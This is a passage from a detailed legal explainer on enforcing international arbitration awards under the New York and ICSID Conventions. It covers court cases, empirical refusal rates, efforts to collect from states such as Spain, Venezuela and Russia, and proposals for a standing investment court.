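The New York Convention has 172 member states, according to ICCA. When a state joins, it may promise to enforce only awards made in other member states, or only awards in disputes that its own law regards as commercial. The United States, China and India chose both limits, while Germany and Brazil apparently chose neither, according to Bermann, a Columbia law professor who surveyed 44 jurisdictions. The Delhi High Court said in 2018 and 2019 that arbitration under an investment treaty is not commercial, so an investor that wins such a case against India may be unable to enforce the award there under the commercial limit.

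Article II of the New York Convention, reprinted in the Centre for International Law's *1958 Convention on the Recognition and Enforcement of Foreign Arbitral Awards* (1958), protects the agreement to arbitrate. If one side sues over a dispute that the parties agreed in writing to arbitrate, the court must send them to arbitration when the other side asks, unless the agreement is "null and void, inoperative or incapable of being performed". Without Article II, a party could escape arbitration by getting to a friendly court first. The drafters added it only in the last days of the 1958 conference, from a Dutch proposal.

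Article III requires courts to recognize foreign awards as binding and enforce them under local procedure. Courts may not charge substantially higher fees or impose substantially more onerous conditions than they do for domestic awards.

Article IV requires the winner to supply the original award and arbitration agreement, or certified copies, with a certified translation if the court works in another language. Under an earlier treaty of 1927, the winner also needed a declaration from the courts at the seat that the award was enforceable. Pieter Sanders, a Dutch delegate who helped draft the New York Convention, explained in ICCA's handbook that the Dutch proposal abolished this double approval. The proposal also limited the grounds for refusal to seven and made the loser prove them.

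### The seven grounds in Article V

Once the winner has produced the required documents, the court must enforce the award unless one of the grounds in Article V applies. The loser must raise and prove the five grounds in Article V(1), a burden that Fries and colleagues describe as heavy. The court can raise the two in Article V(2) on its own initiative. Domestic law cannot add other grounds.

| Ground | Would probably justify refusal | Would probably not |
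|---|---|---|
| V(1)(a) Incapacity or invalid agreement | Someone forged a signature on the arbitration agreement | The state's own law forbids its ministries to arbitrate |
| V(1)(b) No proper notice or hearing | The loser first hears of the case after the award | The tribunal refuses to move a hearing for one witness |
| V(1)(c) Decision beyond the scope | The award also decides a dispute under another contract with no arbitration clause | The tribunal reads a limit on damages narrowly |
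| V(1)(d) Irregular tribunal or procedure | One person decides, though the parties had agreed on three | The tribunal breaks a minor filing rule and the result is the same |
| V(1)(e) Not binding, set aside or suspended | A court at the seat has set the award aside | The loser has applied to set it aside and is waiting |
| V(2)(a) Subject not arbitrable | The award dissolves a marriage | The dispute touches on foreign policy |
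| V(2)(b) Public policy | The winner bribed an arbitrator | The tribunal misread the contract |

Courts do not retry the merits, meaning who should have won. A judge who is sure the tribunal misread the mining company's tax clause still has to enforce the award. If the award covers one matter the parties agreed to arbitrate and another they did not, the court can enforce the part they agreed to arbitrate, provided the two can be separated.

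Capacity and arbitrability would be the obvious grounds to raise against an award in favor of an AI party.

### Whether the loser ever agreed to arbitrate

Courts re-examine whether an arbitration agreement existed, even if the tribunal has already ruled on it. The best-known example is the UK Supreme Court's *Dallah Real Estate and Tourism Holding Company v Ministry of Religious Affairs* (2010). Dallah, which provided services for pilgrims in Saudi Arabia, negotiated with Pakistan's government to build housing for Pakistani pilgrims. In 1996 Pakistan's president created a trust by temporary decree, and the trust, rather than the government, signed the contract. Later that year the government fell, its successor let the decree lapse, and the trust ceased to exist.

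Dallah took the government to arbitration in Paris. Throughout, the government denied that it had agreed to arbitrate, but the tribunal decided that the government was "a true party" to the contract and in 2006 ordered it to pay about $20.6 million. Dallah then asked the English courts to enforce the award.

French law governed whether the arbitration agreement bound the government, because the award was made in France. It required a common intention to bind the government, which a court infers from the conduct of everyone involved. The government had to prove that it was not bound, and the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2010) records that the court ruled unanimously in its favour. The New Law Journal's *Arbitration—Award—Enforcement* (2010) reports that an English court is entitled "and indeed bound" to revisit a tribunal's ruling on its own jurisdiction when the losing party tries to prove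 that no agreement bound it. This seems right, since a tribunal could otherwise give itself power over anyone by declaring that they had consented.

Pakistan had meanwhile asked the Paris Court of Appeal to set the award aside. In February 2011 that court refused, finding that the government had behaved as the real party all along. The two courts therefore disagreed on the same question about the same award, though both applied the same country's law.

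Dallah also argued that the court could enforce the award even if the ground applied, because Article V says only that a court "may" refuse. The UK Supreme Court declined to enforce it, according to the court's *Press Summary of Dallah Real Estate and Tourism Holding Company* (2010). It thought it would be remarkable if "may" let a court enforce an award made without jurisdiction, absent a new circumstance such as another agreement.

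Lawyers still dispute how much discretion courts have. Some read the French version of the treaty, which is equally authentic, to mean that courts "shall" refuse enforcement. Fries and colleagues report that legislatures and courts in many countries nevertheless recognize some discretion. This discretion is most useful when a procedural defect made no difference to the outcome.

### Hearings, scope and irregular tribunals

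*Parsons & Whittemore*, a 1974 decision of the federal appeals court in New York, is the classic example of courts reading the other grounds narrowly. The American company Parsons & Whittemore had agreed to build a paperboard mill in Alexandria and run it for a year. Its staff left around the time of the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967, when Egypt broke off relations with the United States and expelled most Americans. The Egyptian customer claimed damages, and the tribunal awarded it about $312,000 and costs. The tribunal accepted the war as an excuse for about a month but found that the company had then made little effort to get the special visas its staff needed to return.

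The company resisted enforcement on almost every ground it could find:

| Objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Public policy: an American company had to leave when relations broke down | Refusal requires a violation of "most basic notions of morality and justice", and American foreign policy is not the same thing |
| Not arbitrable: the dispute involved foreign policy | A private contract dispute can touch on politics and still be arbitrable |
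| No proper hearing: the tribunal would not reschedule for a witness, a former American diplomat | Parties who choose arbitration accept that some witnesses will be unavailable |
| Beyond the scope: the tribunal awarded $185,000 for lost production, which the contract seemed to exclude | The tribunal had interpreted the contract, which was its job |

The rule on scope is the hardest for the losing party to accept. A company may have agreed to a contract only because a clause limited its liability, and the tribunal can still interpret that clause so that the limit doesn't apply. But if courts reviewed every such interpretation, Article V(1)(c) would allow an appeal on the merits.

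Whether a court refuses enforcement under Article V(1)(d) because of how the parties chose the tribunal depends on the facts. In a 1994 Hong Kong case, the parties had agreed to arbitrate in Beijing, but the case went ahead in Shenzhen with arbitrators from the wrong list. The court accepted that the ground technically applied but enforced the award anyway, since the loser had taken part with full knowledge of the problem. In 2005 the appeals court in New York was stricter. It refused to enforce an award because the two party-appointed arbitrators had not really tried to agree on a third, which the contract required before anyone else could choose one.

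### Awards that courts at the seat have set aside

If the loser has asked a court at the seat to set the award aside, Article VI lets a court elsewhere wait for the result before deciding whether to enforce the award, and order the loser to put up security in the meantime. If the court at the seat sets the award aside, Article V(1)(e) lets courts elsewhere refuse to enforce it, and most do.

The difficult cases arise when the court at the seat belongs to the state that lost. A Mexican subsidiary of the American company KBR built gas platforms for Pemex, Mexico's state oil company, under contracts that provided for arbitration in Mexico City. In 2009 the tribunal awarded the subsidiary about $300 million. A Mexican court set the award aside in 2011, relying partly on a law, passed during the arbitration, that barred arbitrators from deciding such disputes. By then it was too late for the subsidiary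 to sue in the court that the new law required.

The appeals court in New York enforced the award in 2016. It held that deferring to the Mexican judgment would violate basic notions of justice, because Mexico had applied a law retroactively to an earlier promise and left the company with no forum for its claims. Pemex then settled for about $435 million, including interest, which the company recovered only because Pemex had assets at risk in the United States.

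American courts rarely do this. In 2007 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to enforce an award of more than $60 million against an electricity company owned by the Colombian state. Colombia's highest administrative court had set the award aside because Colombian law at the time did not expressly allow the arbitration rules the parties had chosen. That reason seems weak too, and an investor would have struggled to predict which of the two cases its own would resemble.

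French courts are much readier to enforce awards that have been set aside abroad. Article VII of the convention lets the winner rely on any more favorable law in the country where it seeks enforcement, and French law does not treat annulment abroad as a reason to refuse. A United Nations guide calls the convention a "ceiling" on the control that courts may exercise, so each country is free to exercise less.

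The French approach can produce contradictory results. Hilmarton claimed a consultancy fee from OTV, a French firm, and a tribunal in Geneva rejected the claim. Swiss courts set that award aside, but France's highest court recognized it anyway in 1994. By then, a second Swiss tribunal had ordered OTV to pay. France would not recognize the second award because it had already recognized the first, but an English court enforced the second award against OTV in 1999.

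### Fraud and the award against Nigeria

Narrow review works badly when one side has deceived the tribunal. In 2010 Nigeria's petroleum ministry signed a 20-year contract with Process and Industrial Developments (P&ID), a small company registered in the British Virgin Islands. Nigeria was to supply gas and P&ID was to build a plant to process it, but neither did. In 2017 a tribunal seated in London ordered Nigeria to pay $6.6 billion for lost profits, plus interest at 7 percent. By 2023 the debt had grown to more than $11 billion.

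In October 2023 the English High Court found that P&ID had obtained the award by fraud. The company had bribed the ministry's legal director when it won the contract, and kept paying her during the arbitration to keep her quiet. One of its founders gave the tribunal evidence that hid the bribery. P&ID had also received Nigeria's confidential legal documents and used them to track its defense. The judge, Robin Knowles, set the award aside that December.

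Nigeria had applied almost three years after the award, beyond the 28-day limit. The court extended the deadline because the early evidence of fraud was strong. Some of that evidence came from bank records that Nigeria had obtained through American courts. The tribunal, chaired by a retired British law lord, had missed the fraud. Knowles pointed out that because arbitration is private, neither the press nor the public had been able to scrutinize the case.

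Knowles applied England's arbitration statute, which allows a court to set aside an award obtained by fraud or contrary to public policy. Courts elsewhere could have refused to enforce the award under Article V(2)(b), and after the London ruling they could also rely on Article V(1)(e).

An ICSID award obtained in this way would be harder to undo. Article 52 covers corruption by a tribunal member but does not mention fraud by a party, and national courts cannot intervene. The state's clearest remedy would be revision, a separate procedure for newly discovered facts that would have changed the result. The state would have to apply within 90 days of discovering the fraud and within three years of the award. The original tribunal would hear the application if its members were still available.

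Making fraud easier to raise would also have a drawback, because losing parties already often allege violations of public policy. *Empirical Analysis of National Court Judgements in Commercial Arbitration* (Sasson, 2022) reports that they did so in 44 percent of enforcement cases and 38 percent of set-aside cases, and that the objection succeeded about a fifth of the time.

### How often courts refuse

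Arbitration specialists often say that courts enforce about 90 percent of international awards. *Empirical Analysis of National Court Enforcement* (Alford and Baltag, 2022) tested this figure using decisions in the Kluwer Arbitration database from courts in 74 jurisdictions between January 2010 and June 2020. Courts enforced the award in 73 percent of 553 enforcement actions. In 504 set-aside actions, they set the award aside 23 percent of the time.

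The second figure is comparable with the 18 percent of decided ICSID applications that led to annulment. ICSID's headline rate of 5 percent is lower mainly because it is a share of all awards.

Wolters Kluwer's *Do National Courts Really Give Effect to 90% of All International Arbitral Awards?* summarizes a later American study that criticizes relying on such databases. Publishers collect decisions with interesting legal argument because lawyers use the databases for research. A one-paragraph decision enforcing an uncontested award usually contains none. The researchers instead used US federal court dockets, which list every case, and found 960 petitions to confirm, enforce or set aside international awards between 2011 and 2019. Only 92 of these had opinions in the Kluwer database.

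| Petitions that US courts decided | Award failed on grounds in arbitration law | Award failed for any reason, including procedure |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.3% | 8.0% |
| Contested by the loser | 5.7% | 14.6% |
| Contested, seat in the United States | 3.3% | 7.3% |
| Contested, seat abroad | 10.8% | 26.9% |

These figures leave out settlements, voluntary dismissals and a few partial confirmations. Procedural failures include cases where the court lacked jurisdiction over the losing party, often because that party had no connection with the United States.

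Selective publication could explain much of the gap between the studies. If a failed petition were four times as likely as a successful one to reach the database, a true failure rate of 8 percent would appear as 26 percent in the database. Sasson, who worked on the 2022 project, acknowledges that the database's editors chose which decisions to include.

But the studies also count different things. The lowest American figures include unopposed petitions and awards that American courts were confirming at the seat. When a winner brought a foreign award to an American court and the loser opposed it, the failure rate was 27 percent, the same as the worldwide figure in the 2022 study, though the match may be a coincidence. The "90 percent" figure is therefore too low for petitions in general and too high for contested foreign awards, where the winner most needs the convention. Most of the extra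 failures were procedural, though, and the study suggests that parties could avoid some of them by consenting to American jurisdiction in their arbitration agreement.

None of this says much about awards against states. Governments were parties in only 6 percent of the cases in the 2022 data.

Alford and Baltag found no significant differences between countries, but their 553 enforcement actions across 74 jurisdictions average only seven or eight each, too few to detect any but very large differences. The law does vary between countries. Indonesia's Supreme Court refused to apply the convention in 1984 because the country had passed no law to implement it, and changed course only with a regulation in 1990. Vietnam joined on the condition that its courts would interpret the convention under Vietnamese law. In China, a lower court that wants to refuse a foreign award needs approval from higher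 courts, ultimately the Supreme People's Court, so refusing an award takes more work than enforcing it.

Even reliable national figures would be hard to compare, because the winner chooses where to seek enforcement. If winners avoid a country's courts unless the loser has no assets anywhere else, the cases there will be unusual. A country that rarely refuses enforcement may also attract weak petitions.

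A winner who cannot enforce an award in one country can try another. If two courts each refused 27 percent of awards independently, both would refuse the same award only about 7 percent of the time. In practice refusals are not independent, because a defect such as a forged arbitration agreement counts against the award in every court, but *Dallah* shows that a second country can still be worth trying.

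## Collecting from a state that refuses to pay

When a government ignores an award, the investor has to find property the government owns abroad and persuade a court there to seize it. At the end of 2025, twenty-seven investors held unpaid awards against Spain over its cuts to renewable-energy subsidies. Courts in several countries have accepted such awards as binding, but Spain has paid only one.

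### From demand to seizure

The investor usually begins by writing to the government, and may offer to take less in return for quick payment. If that fails, the investor goes to court.

| Step | What the investor wants | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Demand | Payment, perhaps at a discount | The government refuses or has no money |
| Recognition | A court order accepting the award as binding | Immunity from suit or, outside ICSID, the New York Convention's grounds for refusal |
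| Search | Documents showing what the state owns and where | Separate state companies, military secrecy |
| Execution | Seizure or sale of a particular asset | Immunity from execution |

Suppose the mining company wins $70 million and registers its award in London. The host state has an embassy there, a bank account for paying the embassy's bills, a large central-bank deposit, and an office building that it rents to an insurer. The company can probably seize only the office building.

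English law generally lets creditors seize a state's property only if the state uses it for commercial purposes, and protects central-bank property even then. In *Alcom v Colombia* (1984), the House of Lords held that creditors could not seize an embassy's ordinary bank account, even though some of the money went on commercial purchases. American law also protects military property and a central bank's own funds. In 2012 a holder of defaulted Argentine bonds had an Argentine navy training ship detained in Ghana, but an international tribunal ordered its release that December.

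These protections exist for good reasons. Few central banks would keep reserves in London or New York if any creditor could freeze them, and an embassy with no bank account would soon have to close. But the protections cover much of what a typical government keeps abroad.

### Immunity from suit and from execution

Immunity from suit stops a court from hearing a case against a foreign state, while immunity from execution stops it from seizing the state's property. Under the ICSID Convention, a state can lose its immunity from suit and still keep its immunity from execution. The duty to enforce awards in Article 54 is subject to Article 55, which leaves each country's law on immunity from execution unchanged.

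Spain argued that it was immune even from recognition of an award against it. The UK Supreme Court ruled on this argument in 2026, in appeals by Spain and Zimbabwe. Fenwick Elliott's *State immunity and enforcement of ICSID arbitration awards* describes both cases. Two companies known as Antin claimed to have invested €139.5 million in Spanish solar projects, relying on incentives from 2007. They won €101 million after Spain changed the rules. Zimbabwe owed about $124 million, plus interest, for expropriating forestry investments.

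The lower courts had rejected both immunity claims but disagreed about why. One judge thought registering an ICSID award was a purely administrative act, so immunity from suit did not apply. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the two states had submitted to the English courts by agreeing to Article 54. A state can waive immunity in a treaty that doesn't use the word "waiver", if the treaty's terms clearly and necessarily show the state's consent. This seems right, because requiring every member's courts to enforce an award would achieve little if the debtor could stop them from hearing the case. The investors still had no right to seize any particular property.

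The Singapore High Court (2026) considered a related argument in February, in a case brought by Dutch companies in the NextEra energy group. Spain argued that it could not have submitted to Singapore's courts unless it had validly agreed to arbitrate with EU investors, and it denied having done so because of the *Achmea* and *Komstroy* rulings. Judge Andre Maniam rejected the claim that submission depended on such an agreement, as English and Australian courts had already done. He noted that courts in several countries treat joining the ICSID Convention as submission in itself.

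Australia's highest court had reached the same conclusion in 2023, but said the waiver did not extend to execution. The Federal Court of Australia later ordered Spain to pay about €469 million on four awards, of which NextEra's €290.6 million was the largest, according to Chambers' *Investor-State Arbitration 2025* (2025).

Transnational Litigation Blog notes that it is less settled whether a state waives immunity from suit by joining the New York Convention. Investors with non-ICSID awards can often rely instead on national laws that remove this immunity once a state has agreed to arbitrate.

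### What Spain owes and has paid

The Corner's *Belgian Courts Seize €482 Million from Spanish State-Owned Enaire* gives the unpaid sums as of December 2025:

| | € million |
|---|---|
| Awards | 1,754.7 |
| Interest for late payment | 297.6 |
| Legal costs and fees | 238.7 |
| Total owed | about 2,291 |

Spain's one payment was €32 million, about 1.4 percent of what it would otherwise have owed. It went toward an award that the Japanese company JGC won in 2021. Chambers reports that the money came from funds deposited in Belgium in July 2024 after a seizure, so the payment was hardly voluntary. Gibson Dunn (2025), the law firm that represented the creditor, said this was the first time Spain had paid a judgment enforcing an arbitration award.

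Spain's delay in paying has added about 31 percent to its unpaid awards in interest and legal costs. Interest alone adds only 17 percent, although some of the awards are many years old. A government that expects to settle at a discount could still pay less by waiting.

Spain argues that EU law forbids it to pay. In 2025 the European Commission ruled on the Antin award under the EU's state aid rules, which restrict government subsidies to companies. According to a Spanish statement published by italaw, a database of investment cases, the Commission ordered Spain not to pay the €101 million to Antin or to anyone who had bought the award. Spain must therefore break either the Commission's order or its obligations under the ICSID Convention.

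The Commission's concern extends beyond investors from the EU. *Bruselas investiga el único pago que ha hecho España por los laudos* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2026) reports that it has opened an investigation into Spain's payment on JGC's award. JGC is Japanese, so the EU court's objection to arbitration between EU investors and EU states does not apply. Euronews (2026), which describes a €106 million award to another Japanese investor, Eurus, reports that the Commission has also backed Spain in an American court.

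Spain may have more room to pay than it claims. In August 2026 a federal court in Washington noted that Spain had not shown it had recently asked the Commission for permission to pay the Antin award or post security for it. In November an Advocate General, who advises the EU court before it rules but cannot bind it, gave an opinion that also appears to weaken Spain's position. *La UE tumba la excusa de Sánchez para seguir impagando los laudos* (Sánchez de la Cruz, 2026), a report in a newspaper hostile to the government, says the opinion demolishes Spain's main argument.

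### American judgments and the search for assets

American courts can hear a case to enforce an award against a foreign state if there is an arbitration agreement, an award and a treaty that may govern enforcement. In August 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that the Energy Charter Treaty supplied the agreement, because Spain had made its offer to arbitrate for investors' benefit. The court treated whether the offer covered investors from the EU as a separate question about its scope.

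Spain asked the Supreme Court to reverse that ruling. The US Solicitor General, who represents the government there, thought judges should decide whether the agreement covered the particular plaintiff. But he advised the court not to take the case, since Spain would probably lose anyway. A state cannot normally use its internal law to escape a treaty, and he thought the same applied to EU law. The court declined to hear the appeal on June 29, 2026, which set no precedent but left the lower court's ruling in force. King & Spalding celebrated the result in *K&S Obtains Supreme Court Victory in Renewable Energy Arbitration Enforcement Dispute* (2026).

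More judgments followed:

- In early July, a judge entered judgment for more than $28.1 million over wind-energy incentives, according to Mealey's *Judge Awards $28.1M Against Spain In ICSID Energy Award Case* (2026).
- In August, a court refused to suspend the Antin judgment, by then worth €135.7 million, and let the creditors pursue Spanish assets anywhere in the country, according to Balseiro (2026), in *Estados Unidos abre la puerta a incautar 135 millones de euros*.
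- In September, a judge ordered Spain to pay more than €106 million on the Eurus award, according to Law360's *Spain Ordered To Pay Blasket Over €106M In Energy Dispute*.
- By early October, four further judgments had added €98.1 million and brought the American total to 13, according to El Español's *La Justicia de Estados Unidos suma cuatro nuevas condenas contra España* (2026).

Economía Digital's *España suma cuatro nuevas condenas en EEUU por el conflicto* (2026) put Spain's enforceable debt at about €935 million. Spain planned to keep fighting, using points the Solicitor General had raised, according to Law360's *Spain To Seek 2nd Chance In Award Enforcement Cases*.

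A creditor with a judgment against a state still has to find assets to collect. Aceris Law's *Blasket v. Spain* (2026) describes one such search. Blasket, an American fund that buys arbitration awards, held a judgment against Spain for €77 million plus interest and costs. It wanted documents from SEPI, Spain's state industrial holding company, and from the Instituto Cervantes, which promotes Spanish language and culture. It also sent demands to two defense contractors, Raytheon and Palantir, about Spain's Patriot missiles and a military intelligence system.

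On June 12, 2026, Judge Beryl Howell refused to treat the two Spanish bodies as Spain itself. American courts presume that a state-owned company is separate from the state. To overcome that presumption, a creditor has to show that the company is the state's "alter ego", usually because the state controls it so closely that the two aren't really separate. Howell also blocked the demands to the defense contractors until Blasket had looked for less sensitive assets. Blasket could still question Spain about its dealings with the two bodies and try again later.

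*Spain dismisses threat World Cup team's assets could be seized* (Micheletti, 2026) reported that, during the World Cup in the United States, a fund went after companies with financial ties to Spain's football team over claims worth nearly $580 million. An American court rejected the attempt and found that the football federation ran its own budget, according to *Guerra judicial por las renovables* (Economía Digital, 2026).

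Creditors had more success for a while in Belgium. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organization, collects charges from airlines and passes Spain's share to Enaire, the state company that runs Spanish air traffic control. In July 2025 Eurus obtained an order to seize more than €207 million of these payments, and by December OperaFund, another investor, had an order covering €482.4 million. Even with these orders, creditors still had to argue that the charges belonged to Spain and not to Enaire before they could collect the money. One judge rejected that argument in a case that went to the Brussels Court of Appeal.

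In October 2026 a Belgian court annulled an order that had let Blasket seize about €75 million of the payments, according to Ponce de León's *La justicia belga da la razón a España por el impago* (2026). The court held that enforcing the awards was illegal, according to Europa Press's *Justicia belga anula embargo de Blasket contra España al declarar ilegal ejecución* (2026).

### Selling an award

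Many investors would rather sell an award than spend years collecting it. Suppose the mining company has an even chance of receiving its $70 million in six years. If it discounts future money at 10 percent a year, the award is worth about $20 million today, before the cost of the search. If the award also earns 10 percent interest while the company waits, it is worth $35 million today. In the earlier example the company lost 30 on the mine when the state broke its promise, so whether it would have built the mine could depend on the interest rate alone.

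A fund can pay more for an award than it is worth to the investor if the fund is better at finding the state's assets or can spread the cost over many awards. But the fund must be able to enforce the award it buys. OperaFund and another investor won about €30 million from Spain in 2019, registered the award in England in 2021 and assigned it to Blasket in 2024. On November 2, 2026, the English Court of Appeal held that the assignment was ineffective and that Blasket could not take the investors' place in the case.

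WilmerHale's *Court of Appeal Rules that ICSID Awards Cannot be Assigned or Enforced* (2026) sets out the court's reasoning. Neither the ICSID Convention nor the Energy Charter Treaty mentions assignment, and the court found no rule of customary international law that lets the holder of a treaty right transfer it without the consent of the state that owes the obligation. Treaties protect only investors who meet conditions such as nationality, and a sale could give the right to someone the states had never agreed to protect. Blasket argued that it had bought something like a debt, but the court answered that an ICSID award gets its force from the convention, which gives the parties to the dispute the right to enforce it.

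When Blasket bought the award, a tribunal had already decided that the investors qualified, and Spain owed the same sum whoever collected it. The nationality argument is therefore weaker than it would be if Blasket had bought a claim that no tribunal had heard. American judges have entered judgments for Blasket on awards it bought. The English ruling also appears to cover only awards under the ICSID Convention.

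An investor could keep the award in its own name and promise the proceeds to a buyer, but the buyer would then depend on the investor's cooperation and solvency. The ruling would also hinder an AI party that had to change proxies. If the old proxy had won an ICSID award, the new one could not enforce it in England.

### Venezuela and Citgo's parent company

Creditors of Venezuela overcame the presumption that had stopped Blasket. In 2011 Venezuela cancelled the rights of Crystallex, a Canadian company, to a gold deposit, and in 2016 a tribunal awarded the company $1.2 billion plus interest. Venezuela paid about $500 million under a settlement and then stopped.

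Venezuela's most valuable asset in the United States was the oil refiner Citgo, which it owned indirectly. The state owned the oil company PDVSA, which owned a Delaware company called PDV Holding, which owned Citgo through another holding company. Crystallex's award was against the state, so it had to show that PDVSA was the state's alter ego. Judge Leonard Stark agreed in 2018 because the government had appointed PDVSA's managers, directed its business and used it for political ends. An appeals court upheld his decision in 2019. The ruling allowed creditors to treat PDVSA's shares in PDV Holding as Venezuela's property and have them sold.

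Other creditors joined, with claims of roughly $20 billion in total. In November 2025 Stark approved a sale for about $5.9 billion to Amber Energy, an affiliate of the hedge fund Elliott. Crystallex was near the front of the line, but the price would leave many creditors with nothing. The Venezuelan side appealed. Because of American sanctions on Venezuela, the sale also needed a license from the US Treasury, so the executive branch could still hold up payment after a judge had approved the sale.

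ConocoPhillips had an easier route because one of its awards, for about $2 billion, was against PDVSA itself, so it did not have to prove that PDVSA was Venezuela's alter ego. In 2018 it seized PDVSA's oil and storage facilities on Dutch Caribbean islands. PDVSA needed them for its exports and agreed within months to settle. It paid several hundred million dollars before it defaulted.

### Yukos and Russia

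In 2014, the former majority shareholders of Yukos won awards of about $50 billion against Russia, which had broken up the Russian oil company through tax claims and forced sales. The claimants were Russian-owned companies in Cyprus and the Isle of Man, the kind of corporate structure that the *Tokios* tribunal accepted. The arbitration was seated in The Hague, so Russia could challenge the awards in the Dutch courts.

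A Dutch court set the awards aside in 2016, and an appeals court reinstated them in 2020. Russia then alleged that the shareholders had obtained the awards by fraud. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last appeal in October 2025, by which time the debt, with interest, had passed $65 billion. Earlier that year, English judges had held that the Dutch rulings prevented Russia from reopening the question of whether it had agreed to arbitrate. In the United States, an appeals court sent that question back to the trial judge in August 2025.

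Russia has made no known payment. The shareholders have attached assets such as the Benelux trademarks of Stolichnaya and Moskovskaya vodka, but these are worth far less than the debt. Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of Russian central-bank reserves in 2022. That would cover the awards several times over, but the law usually protects such reserves from creditors, and the sanctions also prevent the money from being moved.

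A smaller award was easier to collect. Franz Sedelmayer, a German businessman, won about $2.4 million from Russia in 1998 over a security business in St. Petersburg. After many years of litigation, he collected by having Russian-owned buildings in Germany and Sweden sold.

| Case | Sum awarded | Known payments by the state | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, renewable energy | €1.75 billion still unpaid, before interest | €32 million | EU law, assets in separate entities |
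| Crystallex v. Venezuela | $1.2 billion plus interest | About $500 million | Other creditors, American sanctions |
| Yukos shareholders v. Russia | About $50 billion | None | Court challenges at the seat, too few seizable assets |

### How often states pay voluntarily

Cases in which a state refuses to pay are unusual. Emmanuel Gaillard and Ilija Mitrev Penusliski reviewed the public record for *State Compliance with Investment Awards* (2020) and concluded that states generally comply. Commercial parties also seem to comply. In a 2008 survey by Queen Mary University of London and PricewaterhouseCoopers, 84 percent of corporate lawyers said that the loser had paid voluntarily in more than three-quarters of their cases.

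Neither source gives an investor a reliable probability of being paid by a particular state. Lawyers surveyed about their company's cases are mostly describing disputes with other companies, which have no immunity. Many payments by states are confidential, and a settlement for half the award can count as compliance. The compliance rate also depends on whether researchers count states, awards or dollars. Suppose nine states each lose one award of $50 million and pay it, while a tenth loses ten awards of $200 million each and pays none. Then 90% of the states have paid, but only 47% of the awards and 18% of the money have been paid.

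| What the researcher counts | Share paid |
|---|---|
| States | 90% |
| Awards | 47% |
| Money | 18% |

All three figures are correct, but an investor who expects to win a large sum from a state that has already refused to pay others should give little weight to the first.

### Pressure outside the courts

Some states pay to avoid penalties other than the seizure of their property. Argentina left several ICSID awards unpaid after its financial crisis, including CMS's $133 million award, which an affiliate of Bank of America had bought. In 2012 the United States suspended Argentina's trade preferences, which lower American tariffs on goods from developing countries. American law requires countries receiving those preferences to act in good faith in honoring awards to US citizens and companies. The United States also opposed development-bank loans to Argentina.

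In October 2013 Argentina settled with the holders of five awards, who accepted a discount of about 25 percent and took government bonds instead of cash. The trade measure probably helped, but Argentina also wanted new World Bank loans and a return to the bond markets, so it is hard to say which pressure mattered most.

Ecuador agreed in 2016 to pay Occidental about $980 million, nearly all of its reduced award. A government that wants foreign capital has a reason to avoid a reputation for default, and a settlement lets it end the dispute for less than the full award. The investor may also prefer 75 percent of the award now to years of searching for assets to seize.

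Spain is much less vulnerable. It does not depend on development aid or trade preferences for poorer countries, and it can borrow without settling with Blasket first. The strongest outside pressure on Spain comes from the Commission, which wants it not to pay.

### Assets under courts the debtor cannot influence

Enforcement depends on the debtor keeping valuable property in a country with independent courts. To be seizable, the property must belong to the debtor, or to a company that courts will treat as the debtor, and the debtor must use it in a way that immunity does not protect. A government can prevent a creditor from collecting, without breaking any law, by holding its foreign wealth through its central bank and giving its companies real independence.

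Judges who are independent of the debtor state may still be bound by the rule it relies on. Belgian courts are independent of Spain but must follow EU law, and Spain got its money back there. EU law does not bind American courts, but the creditors have struggled to find Spanish property in the United States to seize. An investor assessing a host state should therefore ask what the state owns in countries outside its own legal bloc, and whether it could move those assets before a tribunal issues an award.

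The mining company can ask these questions before it builds, when it can still demand a better guarantee. The proxy for an AI party would have to ask them before the system delivered its work. A private developer has no state immunity, so the proxy could seek to seize its bank accounts and data centers wherever courts recognized the award. If a government had made the promise, the proxy would face the same immunities as Spain's creditors and would have no home state to threaten to withdraw the debtor's trade preferences.

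## Replacing appointed tribunals with a standing court

An investment tribunal is formed for one case and dissolves after the award. The parties choose and pay its members. The EU and some other governments would prefer a permanent court, with states electing the judges in advance.

### A new tribunal for every case

Separate tribunals can decide the same dispute differently, as they did in the two claims over Ronald Lauder's Czech television station, TV Nova. Lauder and his Dutch company, CME, complained about the same acts by the media regulator. Lauder's tribunal in London found one breach of the US–Czech treaty but held that the breach had not caused his loss. CME's tribunal in Stockholm held that the regulator had destroyed the company's investment. The Czech Republic was partly to blame for the contradiction, since it had refused to combine the two cases.

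No higher body could decide which tribunal had the law right. Even at ICSID, as *CMS* showed, annulment does not correct legal errors.

Cost is another complaint. In 2012 the OECD estimated that the two sides together spent more than $8 million on an average case, about 82 percent of it on lawyers and experts and 16 percent on arbitrators. A court that charged nothing for its judges would therefore save only about a sixth of the bill unless it also made cases shorter, and appeals would make some of them longer.

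Critics also object to paying arbitrators case by case, which gives arbitrators a reason to care who will hire them next. *Singapore will bid to host international tribunal for investor-state disputes* (Lum, 2026) reports that Singapore's law minister, Edwin Tong, cited doubts about arbitrators' independence when he announced the bid in August. He also cited inconsistent decisions and regulatory chill, and said that more than half of all known treaty cases since 1987 had been filed in the last decade.

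### The EU's proposal and its treaty with Canada

In 2018 the EU's member states authorized the European Commission to negotiate a multilateral investment court. Under the EU's proposal, judges would work full time for a salary and serve one long term. The court would assign cases at random, and an appellate tier would correct errors. States could give the court jurisdiction over disputes under many existing treaties at once instead of renegotiating each one.

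The EU's treaty with Canada, signed in 2016, provides for a smaller version of such a court. A joint committee of the two sides appoints 15 members: five EU nationals, five Canadians and five nationals of other countries. Three members, one from each group, hear each case, and the one from neither side presides. The rotation of members must be random and unpredictable. An appellate tribunal can reverse an award for an error of law or an obvious error of fact.

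The Canadian version does less to protect judges' independence than the global proposal. Members serve five years and the committee can reappoint them once, so anyone who wants a second term has a reason to please the two governments. They also start on a retainer and daily fees instead of a full salary, though they cannot work as lawyers in other investment cases.

The EU's Court of Justice approved this arrangement in 2019, a year after it ruled against treaty arbitration in *Achmea*. The Canadian treaty lets the tribunal consider EU law only as a fact, and the tribunal's reading of that law does not bind EU courts. But the investment court cannot open until every EU state has ratified the treaty, and France's Senate voted against ratification in 2024.

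### What the UN working group has produced

In 2017 UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, asked its Working Group III to consider reforming investor-state arbitration. The group has mostly finished the reforms that keep appointed tribunals, such as the 2023 code of conduct.

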